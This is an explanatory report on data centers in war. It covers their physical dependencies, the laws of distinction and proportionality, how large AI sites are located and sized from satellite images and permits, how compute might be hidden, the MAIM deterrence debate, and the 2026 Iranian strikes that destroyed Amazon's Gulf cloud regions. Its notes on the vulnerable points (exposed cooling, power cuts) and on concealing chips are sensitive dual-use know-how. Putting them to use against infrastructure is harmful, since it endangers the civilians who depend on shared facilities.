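# Data centers as military targets: physical vulnerability, dual-use status and collateral harm

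## Data centers and the rules on attacking them: the basics

A data center is a building or campus of buildings that houses networked computer servers and the power supply, cooling and network links they need. Hospitals keep patient records in data centers, banks process payments there, and armed forces increasingly run their own software in the same buildings. This shared use raises two questions in wartime. The first is whether an enemy may lawfully bomb a building that serves both an army and a hospital. The second is whether bombing it would deprive the army of data or computing power that it could not quickly get elsewhere.

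Armies share data centers with civilians mainly because of the amount of data they need to process. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), explains that only commercial cloud providers, which rent out computing over a network, can currently handle the growing volume of battlefield sensor data. The US Department of Defense buys cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a single contract, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. An Israeli intelligence unit reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. Lawyers call a data center with both military and civilian users a dual-use object, but the label has no legal effect of its own.

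In 2026 the two questions became practical. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, and in October, Ukrainian drones hit three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports strikes on data centers inside two Kyiv office buildings, and w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026) reports strikes on a bank's data center in Tehran. Some writers on AI risk also propose striking data centers to enforce limits on dangerous AI development.

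### What is inside, and what depends on what

The computers sit in server halls, in rows of metal cabinets called racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer from the research group Epoch AI, a standard Nvidia rack for AI work is a little over two meters tall, covers about half a square meter of floor, and holds 72 accelerators, the specialized chips (usually GPUs, or graphics processing units) that do the calculations AI models need. One such rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A rack in a data center that does no AI work commonly draws around 10 kilowatts.

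That electricity comes from the public grid, an on-site power plant, or both. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, for example, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid as it grew. If the main supply fails, backup generators take over, usually diesel ones. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. But these generators are only a stopgap. In the United States, a site that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year faces major permitting requirements, and Epoch AI estimates that generators for a gigawatt-scale site could emit that much in a few hours. A government at war could presumably waive the rule, but the generators could still run only as long as the operator could get enough diesel to the site.

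Chips turn almost all the power they use into heat. Ordinary halls remove it with large fans and air conditioning. In AI halls the heat is too concentrated for that, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water. The water carries the heat to chillers outside the hall, which are in effect very large refrigerators. Some chillers release the heat through a tower where water evaporates, and others draw outside air over their coils. Epoch AI estimates from its data on 99 large AI sites that cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50 percent to the power the computers use.

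The last component is the network. Switches connect the servers in a rack and then the racks to one another, and fiber-optic cables connect the building to the internet and to its sister sites.

A data center needs all of these parts to work. Servers overheat without cooling, the pumps and chillers need electricity as much as the servers do, and without working fiber nobody outside the hall can use the servers. An attacker can therefore stop the servers without hitting any of them. The cooling equipment is especially exposed because at these power densities it has to stand outdoors. Wrecking the chillers halts the work but leaves the stored data in place, whereas a fire in the server hall can destroy both the machines and the data.

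### Cloud sites and AI campuses

An ordinary cloud site runs many small, unrelated jobs, such as websites, email and business software. An AI campus is a very large site whose main purpose is to train or run AI models, and it is designed to work as one machine. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* draws this contrast for the company's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, where a single network joins hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Fairwater covers 315 acres and has three buildings with a total of 1.2 million square feet under roof. The historical average for a data center is about 100,000 square feet, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Large AI sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, roughly the demand of a city like San Diego.

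Cloud sites and AI campuses differ in how far the effects of damage spread and in how much civilians would lose. If part of a cloud site burns, the customers on those servers lose service, but other customers may keep theirs. On an AI campus, the chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so damage to one building or to the network between buildings could stall the entire job. Civilians tend to have more to lose at a cloud site, which may hold the records of thousands of unrelated organizations, including hospitals. A campus that only trains models holds little that patients would need right away. Some sites do both kinds of work, as two of the three Yandex sites did.

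Training produces a model. The software reads text in small units, or tokens, predicts the next one, checks the prediction against the real text and adjusts the model's internal numbers, repeating this trillions of times. The result is a file of numbers, the model weights, which the owner can copy to other sites. Inference is running the finished model for users. The US National Academies treat training and inference as AI's main workloads, with different power needs, but the distinction has become less clear in practice. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes training as a range of jobs that now includes reinforcement learning (improving a model by rewarding good outputs) and generating artificial training data. Both involve running a model at length, so the same halls can do both training and inference.

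The military effect of striking a training site depends largely on timing. A strike during training delays the model. Once training is over and copies of the weights are stored elsewhere, a strike does not deprive an army of a model it already uses. For this reason, Just Security argues that past training alone does not make a site a lawful target. Destroying a site that runs inference for an army removes that capacity immediately, but only until the army runs the model on other machines.

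Those other machines can be far away. Epoch AI gives the example of a language model in Texas, whose signals reach New York in about 12.5 milliseconds. The model needs on the order of 10 seconds to write a thousand-word answer, so distance hardly affects the wait. But Just Security calls transmission delay the key obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations, and notes that militaries try to move computing close to the fighting for that reason. A server on another continent is fast enough for a staff officer who wants a summary of intercepted messages, but too slow for a weapon tracking a moving vehicle. Much of the computing behind an army may therefore be in a country that is not at war, and UNIDIR warns that this could tempt a belligerent to strike far outside the theater of fighting.

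### Regions and availability zones

Cloud companies plan for buildings to fail by arranging them so that others can take over. The usual terms come from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS's *Global infrastructure* defines a region as a place in the world where the company has several availability zones. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. AWS has over 100 zones worldwide, according to its *Availability Zones*. Zones in the same region do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS designs them to draw on separate electrical substations.

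The zones of a region lie up to about 100 kilometers apart. They need to be far enough apart that one accident does not reach two of them, but close enough for synchronous replication, in which the system writes every change at more than one site before confirming it. Over such distances the delay stays below ten milliseconds. A bank that has set up its software this way can lose a zone and continue from another without losing a payment, while a customer who has put everything in one zone loses service when that zone fails. Copies in a different region are safer still, but they usually lag slightly because the signals have farther to travel.

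AWS lists the shared hazards that it designs zones to survive: utility power failures, water disruption, fiber cuts, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The list does not include war, which makes spare sites more likely to fail together. If each zone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day and failures are independent, two particular zones will fail together about one day in a million. Failures in an attack are not independent, because an enemy who knows the zones' locations and can reach one can very likely reach another 100 kilometers away on the same night, and has a reason to. UNIDIR makes the same criticism more generally, saying that the big cloud companies have strong cybersecurity and plans for natural disasters but did not design their data centers with military threats in mind.

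### Two bodies of law

International law has two separate sets of rules on war. The law on the use of force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may use force. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. The main exceptions are self-defense under Article 51 and action that the Security Council takes or authorizes under Chapter VII. The law of armed conflict, also called *jus in bello* or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties fight once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it.

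A state that invades its neighbor in breach of the UN Charter and the neighbor fighting in self-defense owe each other's civilians the same full protection under the law of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives three reasons for keeping this law separate from the Charter's rules on going to war. First, at least one side has broken the Charter in nearly every war between states, so humanitarian rules that lapsed with a breach would almost never apply. Second, the people being bombed are not responsible for their government's decision to fight. Third, states at war never agree on which of them is the aggressor, so each side would have an excuse to ignore any rule that depended on the answer.

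The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I, codifies the modern rules on targeting, which apply to attackers and defenders alike. Its preamble requires the Protocol to be applied fully to all protected persons, regardless of the origin of the conflict or the causes each party claims to fight for. The preamble also states that nothing in the Protocol may be read as permitting aggression. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence".

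Russia is the aggressor in Ukraine, but both countries must follow the same rules in their fighting, as the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at the US Military Academy, points out. Ukraine therefore cannot justify a strike on a Yandex data center by citing the invasion. It also cannot justify the strike as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, because Article 52 of the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would need neither justification if the Yandex site was a military objective.

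A strike can also comply with every targeting rule and still be illegal because the attacking state had no right to use force. A government that bombed a foreign data center in peacetime would need a justification under the Charter. The bombing would itself start an armed conflict, which is how Just Security interprets Iran's bombardment of the Emirates and Bahrain, so the targeting rules would apply from the first bomb.

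### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction, parties to a conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

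Proportionality applies to attacks on military objectives. It prohibits an attack when the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Precautions are the feasible steps each side must take to spare civilians. An attacker has to check what the target is and choose weapons and methods that limit harm, while a defender has to keep civilians and military objectives apart as far as it can.

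An attack must satisfy all three rules, so proving that an army used a data center is not enough to show that bombing it is lawful. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I, but the same three rules bind them under customary law, which is unwritten and arises from the general practice of states.

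## How easily a large data center can be found

An attacker who wants to follow these rules has to know where a data center is and what runs inside it. Large sites are easy to find, and private researchers locate them using purchased satellite images and public records. It is much harder to learn which customers a hall serves and what software it runs, and satellite images don't show either.

### What gives a large site away

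A large data center is visible from space long before it opens. Free, frequent images from the Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new roofs, though they are too coarse to show cooling units. In sharper commercial images, analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this combination distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory. Drones with thermal cameras can help show whether the data halls are running yet.

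Public records provide much of the remaining information. In the United States, backup generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often includes the owner's name, the address, the number of buildings and even blueprints. Epoch AI researched Colossus 2, SpaceX's AI campus in Tennessee, using a Wall Street Journal profile, a local utility's update on power requests, a SpaceX stock-market filing and a chip count from Elon Musk. Suppliers also know about new sites, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, lists suppliers' records among the ways to find an undeclared site.

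A large data center can be found even if its address is secret. After press reports of new Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers knew only the county. They searched images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. Yandex has not disclosed where its new zones are, but such secrecy works best for a building that does not look like a data center.

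### Estimating size from the cooling

The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much computing a site can do, since it has to match the heat from the chips. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and looks up how much heat similar products can remove. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electrical capacity needed for the computing hardware alone. The division allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At one building on Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. They used their model to estimate the cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

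The method can also go badly wrong. Epoch AI's cooling-tower model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater campus, far too much for a building of that size, because the units were air-cooled condensers rather than cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI therefore compares several sources where possible. For each building at Stargate Abilene, it had six estimates of total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. It believes about 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

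Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, followed by Colossus 2, which led in September, with about 946 and Stargate Abilene with about 824. An error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction puts Colossus 2 anywhere between roughly 680 and 1,320 megawatts, so the order of the three is uncertain. That uncertainty would matter little to an attacker, because the locations are known.

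Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers concentrate on sites of about 100 megawatts or more that opened in 2024 or later. Most of the sites they track are in the United States, but they can also follow sites in more closed countries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from 184 megawatts to 170 in November. Governments with their own satellites and spies can presumably do better. Companies can also buy this kind of tracking from the research firm SemiAnalysis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

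### From chips to megawatts

The calculation also works in the other direction, from a number of chips to the power a site needs. Take 100,000 accelerators, about the capacity of the leading data centers in mid-2024 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Assume that each one, with its share of the server and network equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, and that cooling and electrical losses add another 20 percent:

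100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW of IT power

140 MW × 1.2 = 168 MW in total

That is about a fifth of San Diego's average electricity demand. The 1.4 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable round figure for Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator whose server is rated at 1.28 kilowatts per chip, excluding network equipment. If less efficient cooling raised the factor from 1.2 to 1.4, the total would be 196 megawatts.

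At about 1.7 kilowatts per accelerator, a site with 10,000 accelerators needs about 17 megawatts and one with 1,000 needs about 1.7 megawatts. The visible signs diminish even faster than the power demand, because smaller sites use ordinary cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares sites of different sizes, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip. With 10,000 H100s, a building of only 2,000 square meters needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which looks odd because only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. With 1,000 chips, the site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, a hotel or a supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-meter container, and its air conditioning resembles the units on 43 percent of US commercial buildings.

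Joshua Clymer's satellite-image classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four sites are a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their cutoff of about 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis. An intelligence agency may well be able to find smaller sites. A site below 10 megawatts will also be able to hold more computing each year, because chip performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold annually, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart. If that continues, the computing that needs 168 megawatts today will need about 41 in three years.

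### Hiding a site on purpose

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Most research on concealment comes from people who study AI arms control and want to know whether a country could break a treaty by training models in secret. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody can fully rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

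One way to hide a data center is to build it underground, which also offers some protection from bombs. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) compares sites on the seabed with sites in mines or excavated caverns. Builders could pass off an underground site as mining or civil engineering and run it on private power, and technicians could reach the hardware far more easily than under water. An underwater site might be harder to detect once finished, but its construction would be harder to hide. Scher and Thiergart point out that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data center from any other tunnel. However, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be easily built underground.

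Generating its own power keeps a data center off the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could in principle power a large site covertly. A gas plant would be harder to hide, because others could notice its turbines and fuel supply.

A data center can also be hidden inside a larger facility. The Kyiv data centers that Russia struck were in office buildings, which look like any others from above. A factory or refinery can hide a much larger power load. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) assumes that a secret group of chips needs a host whose average power use is at least five times its own, since a larger share would attract attention. A group of 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and by that standard only around fifty industrial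 sites in the United States are big enough to hide it. Nearly all of them are refineries, chemical complexes, steel mills and other well-documented plants.

Chips split into small groups can be hidden in far more places. A group of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, as much as 20 American households, and Parshall counts some 235,000 US sites that could hide one. But training a large model this way takes many groups that exchange updates over the network, and inspectors need to find only one to expose the scheme. If *k* of *N* possible sites conceal a group, and inspectors visit *n* sites at random, the chance that they miss every group is roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 groups to finish within two years. Fewer than 3,000 inspections a year would then give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A run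 a tenth that size needs only 13 groups, so the same chance of detection requires about 24,000 inspections a year. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000.

These odds hold only if inspectors never overlook a group at a site they visit. If small groups can also hide in the very largest hosts, the number of inspections rises from 3,000 to about 6,700.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each of the roughly 4,000 sites drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility compared the power entering each part of the network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

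A wartime attacker could not count on the same odds of finding a data center. Parshall's inspectors work for a government that trusts its own electricity meters and can enter any building, and the study does not cover off-grid power. In enemy territory, the enemy controls both the meters and the buildings. An attacker might hack the utility or recruit an electrician, but it cannot send thousands of inspectors. Large campuses are therefore easier to find, while an army that needs only a few hundred chips for inference has a good chance of hiding them.

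Tracing the chips may work better than searching for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, though not always to an address. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, estimates that the United States and China could together track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, because most are in giant data centers and the rest can be traced through sales records. Under its proposed US policies, the group expects that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without leaving unambiguous evidence. It calls its uncertainty substantial in *Additional research for Plan A*.

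Sales records are a weak point in that estimate because they can trace chips only until a buyer conceals where they go. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all AI computing in the country.

### Why the work inside is hard to see

Nothing on the outside of a data hall identifies its users. Cloud companies use virtualization software to divide each physical server into several virtual ones, so a hospital and an army can share a machine without seeing each other's data. Customers normally encrypt what they send, so someone who taps the cable can measure the traffic but not read it. Customers can also move their work to another site. After the strikes in the Gulf, most affected Amazon customers restarted in other regions, according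 to the Council on Foreign Relations. A customer can do the same when there has been no attack, without anything changing at the old site.

Even Epoch AI, which can estimate a data center's power from its fans, often cannot tell who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 megawatts of IT power for the site but marks the presumed user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". AI companies often rent computing from other firms under secret contracts, and the users can change without any change to the building. Anthropic, for example, arranged to use SpaceX's Colossus 2 from June 2026. Satellite images also could not have revealed the intercepted calls reportedly stored on Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands.

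A data center's power use can reveal something about the type of work it does. Chips that train a model together calculate in step and then exchange results, so the site's demand rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Demand from inference is less regular because it follows users' requests. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, describes a detector that uses a meter outside the chips to follow the training rhythm as it drifts. The detector could tell training from inference, but the tests used simulated power data. An operator can also pay to disguise the rhythm, and some other loads produce a similar one. Parshall argues that the signal can be visible farther up the grid, in which case an observer would not need a meter at the site.

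Even a perfect detector would show only that a hall is training a model, not whether that model is a customer-service chatbot or software that selects bombing targets. To learn that, an attacker needs a spy, a leak or a successful hack. Lawfare notes that in shared buildings, flaws in virtualization software sometimes let one tenant look into another's environment. An attacker who can't find out what the model is for may have to decide while still in doubt, and Additional Protocol I has a rule for that case.

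### Watching a rival's AI progress

The same difficulty underlies a dispute over whether states can tell how close a rival is to dangerous AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. To time that threat well, a state has to know what its rival is doing.

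Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that a state often will not know how far a rival's AI has advanced. Outsiders can count chips and data centers, but progress also depends on algorithms, which they cannot see. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials in January 2025 with R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals. Spies may also miss progress that comes too suddenly or is spread over too many laboratories. Spying can raise tensions too, because information about a rival's progress can also help the spying state catch up.

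Arnold argues that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack needlessly. It could also miss a new model design and fail to act in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* likewise objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would be a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax enough for capable states to spy on them. They answer the objection that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, before anyone could react, by saying that most projections allow months or years. They also expect that states could agree on inspections and ways to verify where chips are.

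The reply is persuasive about buildings, since today's largest sites are hard to hide. It largely accepts Arnold's point about what happens inside them and relies on espionage and inspections to make up for it. But inspections need the rival's consent. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access that would reassure one side also exposes what the other wants to keep secret, and an article in War on the Rocks applies their argument to AI. A government that expects inspectors' findings to guide a future strike has an even stronger reason to keep them out.

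## What a strike does to a single site: Amazon in the Gulf

The best record of what bombing does to a large data center comes from Amazon, which runs one cloud region in the United Arab Emirates and another in Bahrain. Iranian drones damaged both in the first days of the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the damage comes from short notices that Amazon posted for customers on a public status page. The Stack, a technology news site, found that the company would not answer questions anywhere else. The notices are first-hand, but Amazon wrote them to help customers keep working, and they give few details about the buildings.

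### The first two days

At first Amazon reported trouble in only one of its three Emirati zones. "Objects" had hit a data center in the zone, mec1-az2, and started a fire, and firefighters had cut the power, according to CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. Amazon was waiting for permission to restore power and expected reconnecting the zone to take several hours. Then a second zone, mec1-az3, failed. Nearly 36 hours after its first notice, Amazon named drones as the cause. They had hit two of its Emirati facilities directly, and a nearby strike had damaged a third facility, in Bahrain.

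In Bahrain, one zone went down with a local power problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage there to debris. Just Security could not tell whether the drone had narrowly missed the data center, though Iran later said it had targeted the site.

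Sources disagree even on when the strikes happened. RUSI says the drones hit the Emirati sites before sunrise on March 1, but Amazon put the first impact at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, which is 4:30 p.m. in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware dates all three strikes to March 1, while w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) dates two of them to March 2, the day Amazon announced them.

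### From impact to shutdown

Amazon said the strikes had damaged the structures, interrupted the power supply and in some cases led to "fire suppression activities that resulted in additional water damage". Much of the harm came from what happened in the building after the explosion, including the firefighting.

An explosion destroys nearby equipment. It can also shut down racks the blast never reached, because the server halls in a building share electrical gear and cooling.

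Fire extends the shutdown to parts of the building that the strike did not damage. Firefighters normally cut the electricity before they spray water on electrical equipment, and at mec1-az2 they shut off the generators along with the main supply. Even working backup generators can't keep a site running when the fire service needs the whole building without power. Cooling stops at the same time, so the undamaged halls can run on their remaining battery charge only briefly.

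Water then reaches equipment that the blast and fire left undamaged. Amazon's phrase "fire suppression activities" could mean automatic sprinklers, as Tom's Hardware takes it, or fire hoses, as Just Security's account suggests. Either way, technicians have to dry, inspect and test wet electronics before switching them on, and some of the machines will never work again. They also have to check that the building is sound enough to enter and that its wiring is safe. This takes far longer than restarting a site after an ordinary power cut, when the equipment is intact.

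Amazon's forecasts show how long it can take to understand such damage. On March 1 the company expected recovery to take hours. After naming drones as the cause, it expected a prolonged recovery "given the nature of the physical damage involved". By April 30 it was warning that recovery would take several months, and in September it concluded that it could not restore mec1-az2 at all. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written early in the war by the Washington think tank CSIS, called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. Its assessment of the disruption has held up better than its assessment of the damage. Either the damage to mec1-az2 was worse than it looked from outside, or the equipment deteriorated while the building had no power.

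### Losing two zones out of three

Amazon designs a region to keep running when one zone fails. In the Emirates it lost two within about a day and a half.

The loss of the second zone did much more harm than the loss of the first, partly because of capacity. Suppose a region's customers need 90 units of computing, normally spread evenly over three zones. To survive the loss of one zone, each needs room for 45 units:

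90 ÷ 2 = 45

If two zones fail, the remaining one has room for only 45 of the 90 units, so half the work cannot run even if no data is lost. An operator could plan for this by giving each zone room for all 90 units, but it would then have to build three times the capacity its customers use.

A common arrangement for stored data keeps one copy in each of three zones and confirms a change once two of them hold it. The system can still confirm changes after losing one zone, but not after losing two. The remaining copy may also lack the latest changes, because the two lost zones could have confirmed them without it. A bank's software would then have to stop accepting payments or risk getting balances wrong.

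Customers saw errors of this kind across the region. SC Media's *AWS UAE data center hit by fire after strike* reports that by March 2, Amazon's main storage service and one of its databases were slow and returning errors, and customers often could not get data in or out. Both services spread data over several zones automatically, so customers could be affected even if they had not chosen a damaged zone. Christian (2026) concludes in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

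The third zone, mec1-az1, kept working at the start of March, but on April 30 Amazon described the whole Emirati region as "unable to reliably support customer applications". By September it listed mec1-az1 among the affected zones. Amazon did not explain in its notices what happened there.

In March, Amazon told customers to rebuild from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe", 404 Media reported. Many did so within days, including taxi, delivery and payment apps. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, restored its website by moving it to another Amazon region and recovering the missing data by hand from copies on its office systems, which Amazon did not control.

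### Further strikes on Bahrain

Bahrain at first had less damage than the Emirates but eventually had more. Amazon reported another disruption there in late March, after drone activity. On April 1 the Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported a new strike on Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack had set a company's premises on fire, but did not name the company. Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026) places the strike at the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecom operator that hosts Amazon equipment. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*).

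The evidence for any one of these events is thin, but it is clear that a second Bahraini zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. BTW Media reported that neither Amazon nor either government had confirmed this, and that Amazon's status page showed no new damage. The status page was a poor test because the region was already offline and could not suffer a new outage. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that the Guards released high-resolution satellite images of damage at two sites, in Zallaq and Askar, and that Bloomberg checked them against coarser Sentinel-2 images, which supported the claim. ACLED, a nonprofit that records armed conflict, dates the strikes to July 18 and 21 at Askar and July 24 at Zallaq,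 according to ICT Business.

Gaps in the status page have also misled journalists. Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* dates the initial attack on the Bahrain site to April 30, which is the date of an Amazon notice about earlier damage.

### What Amazon could not restore

On September 15, Amazon told customers that some of their data was gone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes the separate statements Amazon posted for each region. In the Emirates, Amazon could not restore what customers had "hosted exclusively in mec1-az2". In Bahrain, it could not restore anything "hosted exclusively in this Region".

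| Location | Early March 2026 | Amazon's position on September 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Emirates, mec1-az2 | Direct hit, fire, power cut off | Data held only here is lost |
| Emirates, mec1-az3 | Direct hit, zone down | Recovery work continues |
| Emirates, mec1-az1 | Working at first | Affected; recovery work continues |
| Bahrain, whole region | One zone down after a nearby strike | Data held only in this region is lost |

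Other accounts are less exact. The Council on Foreign Relations refers to data held at two of the three facilities damaged in March. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) counts several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates. Amazon's statements do not give a number of buildings, because they refer to zones and regions, and a zone can contain more than one data center. They do show that the loss in Bahrain covers every zone.

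The word "exclusively" matters just as much. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, omits it when quoting Amazon, which makes the loss sound total. A customer with a second copy in Europe lost at most the latest changes, but one who had followed the usual advice and spread copies over several availability zones (AZs) could lose everything if all those zones were in Bahrain. Amazon said that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* applies that statement only to Bahrain.

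A direct hit did not predict which data would be lost. Amazon is still trying to recover mec1-az3, which a drone struck directly, but has given up on data in Bahrain, where the first strike only landed nearby. The later strikes probably explain much of the difference. Amazon issued its statement after the July missiles and did not say which attack caused which damage, though many headlines blame the March drones for the whole loss. Some of the Bahraini data may have been recoverable in June.

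Amazon has not published how much data was lost or how many customers were affected, as CircleID notes. The company says that "most customers" were able to resume work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. Where a damaged zone still gave some access, customers had the months between March and September to copy their data out before Amazon wrote off the rest.

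The sites have recovered much more slowly than the customers. Several zones were still offline in September, half a year after the first strikes, and Amazon gave no date for their return. It had stopped billing customers in both regions by the end of April. Amazon is replacing the damaged equipment in the Emirates and promised news "in the coming months". It promised only an update in early 2027 for Bahrain.

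The effect on the US military is harder to establish. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is not publicly known whether the March strikes affected any of the military's work on Amazon's cloud. According to Tom's Hardware, Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the news site DefenseScoop that sensitive government workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, but that contractors' data and other non-operational data "may have been impacted". If that is right, the strikes harmed Amazon's civilian customers a great deal and the military rather little. But Gorman was describing the general rules for storing such data and had not inspected the damaged servers.

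### Tehran

Amazon's notices are sparse, but nothing comparable exists for the data centers hit in Tehran. The best-known case is a building that belonged to Bank Sepah, a large state-owned bank that pays the salaries of Iranian soldiers and Revolutionary Guards. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) reported that a missile destroyed the building early on March 11, while the bank was processing military pay. The outlet, which is based abroad and opposes the Iranian government, did not identify the source of its information.

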